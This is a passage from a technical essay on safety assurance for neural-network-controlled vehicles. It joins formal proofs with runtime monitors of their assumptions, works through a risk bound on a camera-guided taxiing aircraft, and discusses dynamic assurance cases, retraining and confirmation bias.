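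Szász and colleagues sabotaged these networks. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output very slightly, so it matters mainly when a property only just holds, which does happen. In a cruise-control test with 50 properties, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and two other programs received credit for 17 violations each. Since 34 proofs and 17 violations add up to 51, at least one property counted as both proved and violated. This probably happened because the rules give credit for violations that are valid only within a tolerance of 0.0001, without overturning another program's proof.

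Engineers can reduce the risk by proving the property with a margin. They can also use a computer that always performs the operations in the same order, and a verifier that exactly matches the computer's order and precision.

### Is proof necessary, and is it enough?

Some argue that only proof is good enough for the most serious failures. VNN-COMP 2026 calls formal guarantees "essential for certification" in safety-critical applications. The best argument for this view is that testing and monitoring both fall short. Under the zero-failure bound, demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours would take more failure-free testing than is practical, and the monitored runs may never reach the state that causes the failure.

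The opposing argument is that a proof about the wrong model can lead people to stop looking for the failure it claims to rule out. Suppose a proof rules out a catastrophic failure, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that allows one failure per million hours. The expected failure rate is then one per 100 million hours, ten times the aviation target. Because all the remaining risk comes from the model, reducing it requires evidence about the real vehicle rather than a more rigorous proof.

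Both arguments are sound, and together they suggest that neither kind of evidence is enough alone. Henzinger and colleagues describe monitoring as complementary to verification. A proof can cover rare states that monitored vehicles have not visited, and monitoring can detect errors in the proof's model in the states they do visit. But the two can fail together. If an image generator cannot produce a certain kind of glare, and that glare occurs once in a million runs, the proof does not cover it and the monitor will probably not encounter it until the fleet has flown for years.

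## How can monitoring and proof be joined in one safety argument?

Monitors can check many of a proof's assumptions during operation. Engineers can therefore argue that the risk is low while the assumptions hold, and that if one fails, a monitor will detect the failure in time for the vehicle to stop safely.

### The conditional argument

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) state in a formula that if a model has a property, and the assumptions linking the model to the real system are true, then the real system has the property too. This argument works only if somebody writes the assumptions down. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 research papers and labelled each by subject. About 54% of the labels concerned the model, and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, where a vehicle steered by camera is especially likely to go wrong.

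Suppose a proof shows that the chance of an accident before any assumption fails is at most p per run. Let q be the chance that an assumption fails during the run, and m the chance that the monitor misses such a failure or the vehicle responds too late. An accident can then happen in two ways. It can happen while all the assumptions hold, which has a probability of at most p, or after a failure that nothing dealt with in time, which has a probability of at most q × m. Therefore

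risk ≤ p + q × m

With p at 1 in 10 million and both q and m at 1 in 1,000, the risk is at most 1.1 in a million. If there are several assumptions, each has its own q and m, and the products add up:

risk ≤ p + q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + …

This holds even if the assumptions tend to fail together, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their chances. But each m must apply to the conditions in which that assumption actually fails, including conditions such as low sun that affect both the controller and the monitor. Engineers must also add the risk from needless takeovers.

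| Term | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| p | The proof, and checks on the software that produced it |
| q | Weather records, sensor data and earlier runs in the same conditions |
| m | Injected faults, timed recovery tests and proofs about the monitor's code |

Proofs about a monitor's code already exist. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on NASA drones that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The developers proved that the generated code was correct, and used random tests to show that it would not crash or use too much time or memory. The proof and tests reduce the part of m that comes from programming errors. The monitor can still miss a failure if its rule is wrong or its sensor is inaccurate.

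The weakest term is usually m, especially for unwritten assumptions. No monitor was designed to detect their failure, so m may be close to 1, and q is unknown. A stronger proof does not help with this. In the example above, reducing p a hundredfold would lower the total only from 1.1 to about 1.0 in a million.

### Monitoring a proof's assumptions

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives each assumption of a proof a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption holds, then combines the estimates. One test system was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline. The proof assumed that the vehicle was in a position and heading from which verification had succeeded, and that it moved as the model predicted. The second assumption could fail because a fin sometimes got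 stuck.

If the two monitors give probabilities of 90% and 80%, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives 72%. The probability that both assumptions hold cannot be higher than the lower of the two, so the average, 85%, would be wrong. On the scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), the separate monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66 at predicting whether the vehicle would stay safe, and their product scored 0.82. In the other test, where a car had to build up speed to climb a hill, the separate monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and their product scored 0.78.

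When the assumptions failed, the car succeeded only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time. The bound above counts every missed violation as an accident, so it would be only slightly pessimistic for these two systems but extremely pessimistic for Cao and colleagues' pushed oscillator, which never became unsafe.

The combined probability can still be too high. If each monitor's estimate may be wrong by 10 percentage points, the theory guarantees only that their product, the combined probability, is at most 35 points too high. This guarantee holds only if the assumptions are independent once the combined probability is known. Ruchkin and colleagues acknowledge that treating them as independent is not cautious when violations share a cause.

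A single run cannot show whether an assumption about frequency holds, such as how often a camera network misjudges its position. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-layer guarantee for such assumptions. The inner layer is a proven minimum chance of success if the model of the perception system is right. The outer layer is the confidence, calculated from new data, that the model still fits a new environment. A 5% doubt about the model is a risk that the whole fleet shares, because the model may be wrong in every run rather than in one out of 20.

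In a simulated navigation task, Peper and colleagues proved lower bounds of 69% to 84% on the success rate, depending on the starting point. They divide the state space into small regions and recommend judging a new environment by the median confidence across them, because regions with little data give very low values. The median distinguishes familiar environments from unfamiliar ones, but a safety argument needs the lowest value, because the median can be high even if the model is wrong in the regions where accidents happen.

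Engineers can also write separate proofs for different conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimated an aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A single model built from equal numbers of bright and dark images would have an accuracy of about 73%, which is too low for bright light and too high for darkness. They therefore model each condition separately and calculate the risk of a run that passes from one condition to another. The monitor could then use a light sensor to determine which proof applies.

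### Assurance cases that change in operation

If monitors test the assumptions, the assurance case has to be updated when the results change. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* proposed such updates in 2015, using an example from aviation. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) proposes linking the case to the software operators already use to monitor a vehicle remotely.

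In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) recommend revising the written safety argument between missions, because it is meant to convince people. During a mission, the vehicle needs a number that a program can act on. For a simulated taxiing aircraft, they calculated the probability that it was within 2 m of the centreline, which was about 95% in one example. If the probability of being more than 2 m away reached 30%, the claim of safe taxiing no longer held. The system converted such results into commands to continue, slow down or stop.

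In one test, a camera network trained in clear weather ran under an overcast sky. Its own estimates revealed only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was more than 2 m off the line. The statistical model, which also checked for unusual images, caught 99% of them, but it wrongly rejected 20% of the cases within that limit.

Changes between runs can be harder to notice. Denney and Pai warn of practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safeguards because nothing bad has happened. In their taxiing example, operators who have already relaxed the rule for disconnecting the camera network also delay emergency braking. This raises the risk of a runway excursion to 2.4 in 10,000, 15 times the approved level. Even at that rate, 1,000 taxi operations have a 79% chance of passing without an excursion, so operators could easily think the changes were harmless.

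One objection to frequently updating a safety argument is that having to update it after operation suggests it was invalid from the start (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023, *Dynamic Assurance Cases*). This criticism is fair when the update adds a hazard that the designers overlooked, but less convincing when the original argument stated an estimate, a limit and a plan for revising the estimate.

### The taxiing aircraft as a complete argument

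This example uses invented probabilities and a simplified model. The claim is that the aircraft leaves the runway in at most one taxi operation per million. It taxis at 5 m/s in daylight, and the runway's edges are 10 m from the centreline. Its wheelbase is 5 m and its steering angle is at most 12 degrees, as in the model in *GUARDIAN* (2026).

The proof assumes that the camera network's position error is at most 2 m and its heading error at most 2 degrees. The steering rule, as given at the start, is φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. A constant position error of 2 m makes the aircraft settle 2 m off the line, and a constant heading error of 2 degrees adds 0.44 × 2 / 0.74 = 1.2 m. Errors that vary in the worst possible way add about 1% to this total. An aircraft that starts on the line, pointing along it, therefore stays within 3.2 m of it, and its heading stays within about 7.5 degrees of the line's direction.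 Gusts are random, so suppose a barrier certificate that covers them limits the chance of leaving the runway to 1 in 10 million while the assumptions hold.

The monitor checks the camera assumption by comparing the network's position estimate with satellite navigation, which is accurate to within 1 m in this example. It raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 1 m, so it catches every camera error above 2 m as long as the satellite position is that accurate. It checks the heading against an inertial sensor in the same way.

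The safety argument depends on the aircraft having enough grip to stop within 4 seconds. A short brake test before taxiing and a comparison of wheel speed with ground speed can reveal a slippery surface. If it is slippery, hard braking is the wrong response, so the aircraft has to slow down gently or not start at all.

**Steering assumption.** The aircraft must turn as the model predicts. A third monitor compares the predicted turn with the measured one.

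**Recovery.** In the worst case, the camera fails when the aircraft is 3.2 m from the centreline and pointing 7.5 degrees outwards, and the controller steers fully outwards. If the monitor and switch take 1 second, the aircraft drifts another 1.2 m and turns to 19.7 degrees outwards. The recovery function then straightens the wheel and brakes. The aircraft rolls 10 m in 4 seconds, 3.4 m of it sideways, and stops 7.8 m from the centreline. That leaves 2.2 m to allow for gusts and the distance between the wheels. The aircraft would leave the runway if the delay were 2 seconds, stopping 11.8 m out, or if ice doubled the stopping time, stopping 11.1 m out.

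| Part of the argument | Assumption fails (q) | Missed or too late (m) | Risk per 10 million operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | – | – | 1 |
| Camera | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| Grip | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Steering | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Total | | | 5 |

The target is 10 in 10 million, so half of it is left for causes that the table omits.

The camera's q could come from conformal prediction, which *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applied to a taxiing network. This would take at least 999 recorded runs. Supporting the camera's m would take 15,000 realistic camera failures, all handled in time. If the true figure were 1 in 100, the camera's contribution alone would be ten times the whole target.

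The omitted causes are the hardest part. Showing directly that they contribute less than 5 in 10 million would take 6 million operations without an excursion, twice as many as testing the top claim. The conditional argument therefore reduces, but does not eliminate, the things that only a long record could establish, and engineers have to cover the rest with hazard analysis and varied tests. A betting monitor on the certificate can help because it can detect a violation even if nobody predicted the cause. But it often needs hundreds of readings, so it would protect later flights better than the current one.

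### What must follow an alarm

An alarm from the camera monitor should stop the aircraft and save the images, sensor readings and software version. Engineers must then find out whether the camera or the satellite position was wrong. Until they know, they should treat the camera assumption, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes how software could manage the response to a monitor's alarm. The alarm would reopen the affected claim, and an impact analysis would sort related claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers would then decide whether each claim needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review, based on cost and how critical the claim is. The team has so far built only the design stage, for a nuclear inspection robot, so the response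 to alarms is still a proposal.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a change in the data may invalidate the calibration behind a monitor's threshold even if the vehicle remains safe. Engineers then need to recalibrate the monitor before they can again treat the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety.

If the camera failed in low sun, the operator can ban taxiing in low sun. The proof remains valid, because a proof for a wide range of conditions also covers a narrower range. Suppose there were three failures in 10,000 operations, all among the 500 in low sun. The other 9,500 had no failures, which seems to limit the failure rate to 3.2 in 10,000. But the engineers chose to exclude low sun after seeing where the failures were, so this limit is too optimistic. They need new runs in the remaining conditions to test it.

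If developers and operators cannot find the cause, or cannot separate the dangerous conditions from the safe ones, they should withdraw the function until they can repair it. One unexplained alarm may be false and might justify grounding only one aircraft, but a confirmed fault in shared software affects the whole fleet. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance on the operational phase is still vague and often leaves the process to developers and operators. It would be sensible for them to agree on these responses before service begins, when nobody is under pressure to resume flights.

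### What retraining does to earlier evidence

Retraining may fix the fault, but it creates a different controller. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) treats a network modified using service data as a new model that replaces the old one. The failure-free runs from before retraining show how the old model behaved.

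Engineers can still use some of that evidence. If they know the aircraft's true position when each image was recorded, they can run the new network on the images not used in the retraining and measure its errors. They cannot reuse the old traces in the same way, because the new network would have given different commands, which would have taken the aircraft to different places and produced different images.

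Suppose the old record supports a limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence, and the engineers are 90% sure that the new network is no worse. The 5% and 10% doubts add up to 15%, so the engineers can claim the same limit for the new network with only about 85% confidence. They also need evidence to justify being 90% sure.

How much of the proof still holds after a network is retrained depends on the design. In the taxiing example, the proof covers any network whose errors stay within 2 m and 2 degrees, so retraining the camera network does not invalidate it. The engineers need new evidence only for the camera's q and m. If a network chose the steering angle directly, the certificate's conditions would depend on that network, and engineers would have to check them again at every state after retraining.

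Even a small change to a controller can break its certificate. Suppose retraining raised the speed of the car approaching the wall from 0.5(d − 1) to 1.1(d − 1). The certificate would then fail at every distance, even though every recorded trace of the old controller satisfied it. A certificate retrained along with the controller must also be checked, since the retrained drone certificates of Yu and colleagues still had violations.

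### The risk of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft is an example. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after decades of flying had undermined the safety case.

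In the conditional argument, this bias would leave assumptions off the list and make the values of m too low. A neat formula could make the problem worse by making optimistic guesses look like measurements.

One reply is that the safety case should include the strongest reasons to doubt it. In Assurance 2.0, a method covered by papers listed on SRI's *assurance cases* page, authors are expected to look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to answer each one. Monitoring supports this approach because data from service can contradict a claim regardless of what its author hoped. But the author chooses what to monitor, so a monitored case can have the same blind spots as an unmonitored one.

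Independent reviewers can test for blind spots. Suppose two teams list the proof's assumptions separately. One finds 20, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. If the teams work independently and every assumption is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are probably still missing. Teams with similar training tend to overlook the same assumptions, which makes this estimate too low. The reviewers can also inject faults without telling the monitor's designers which ones to expect, which gives a less biased estimate of m.
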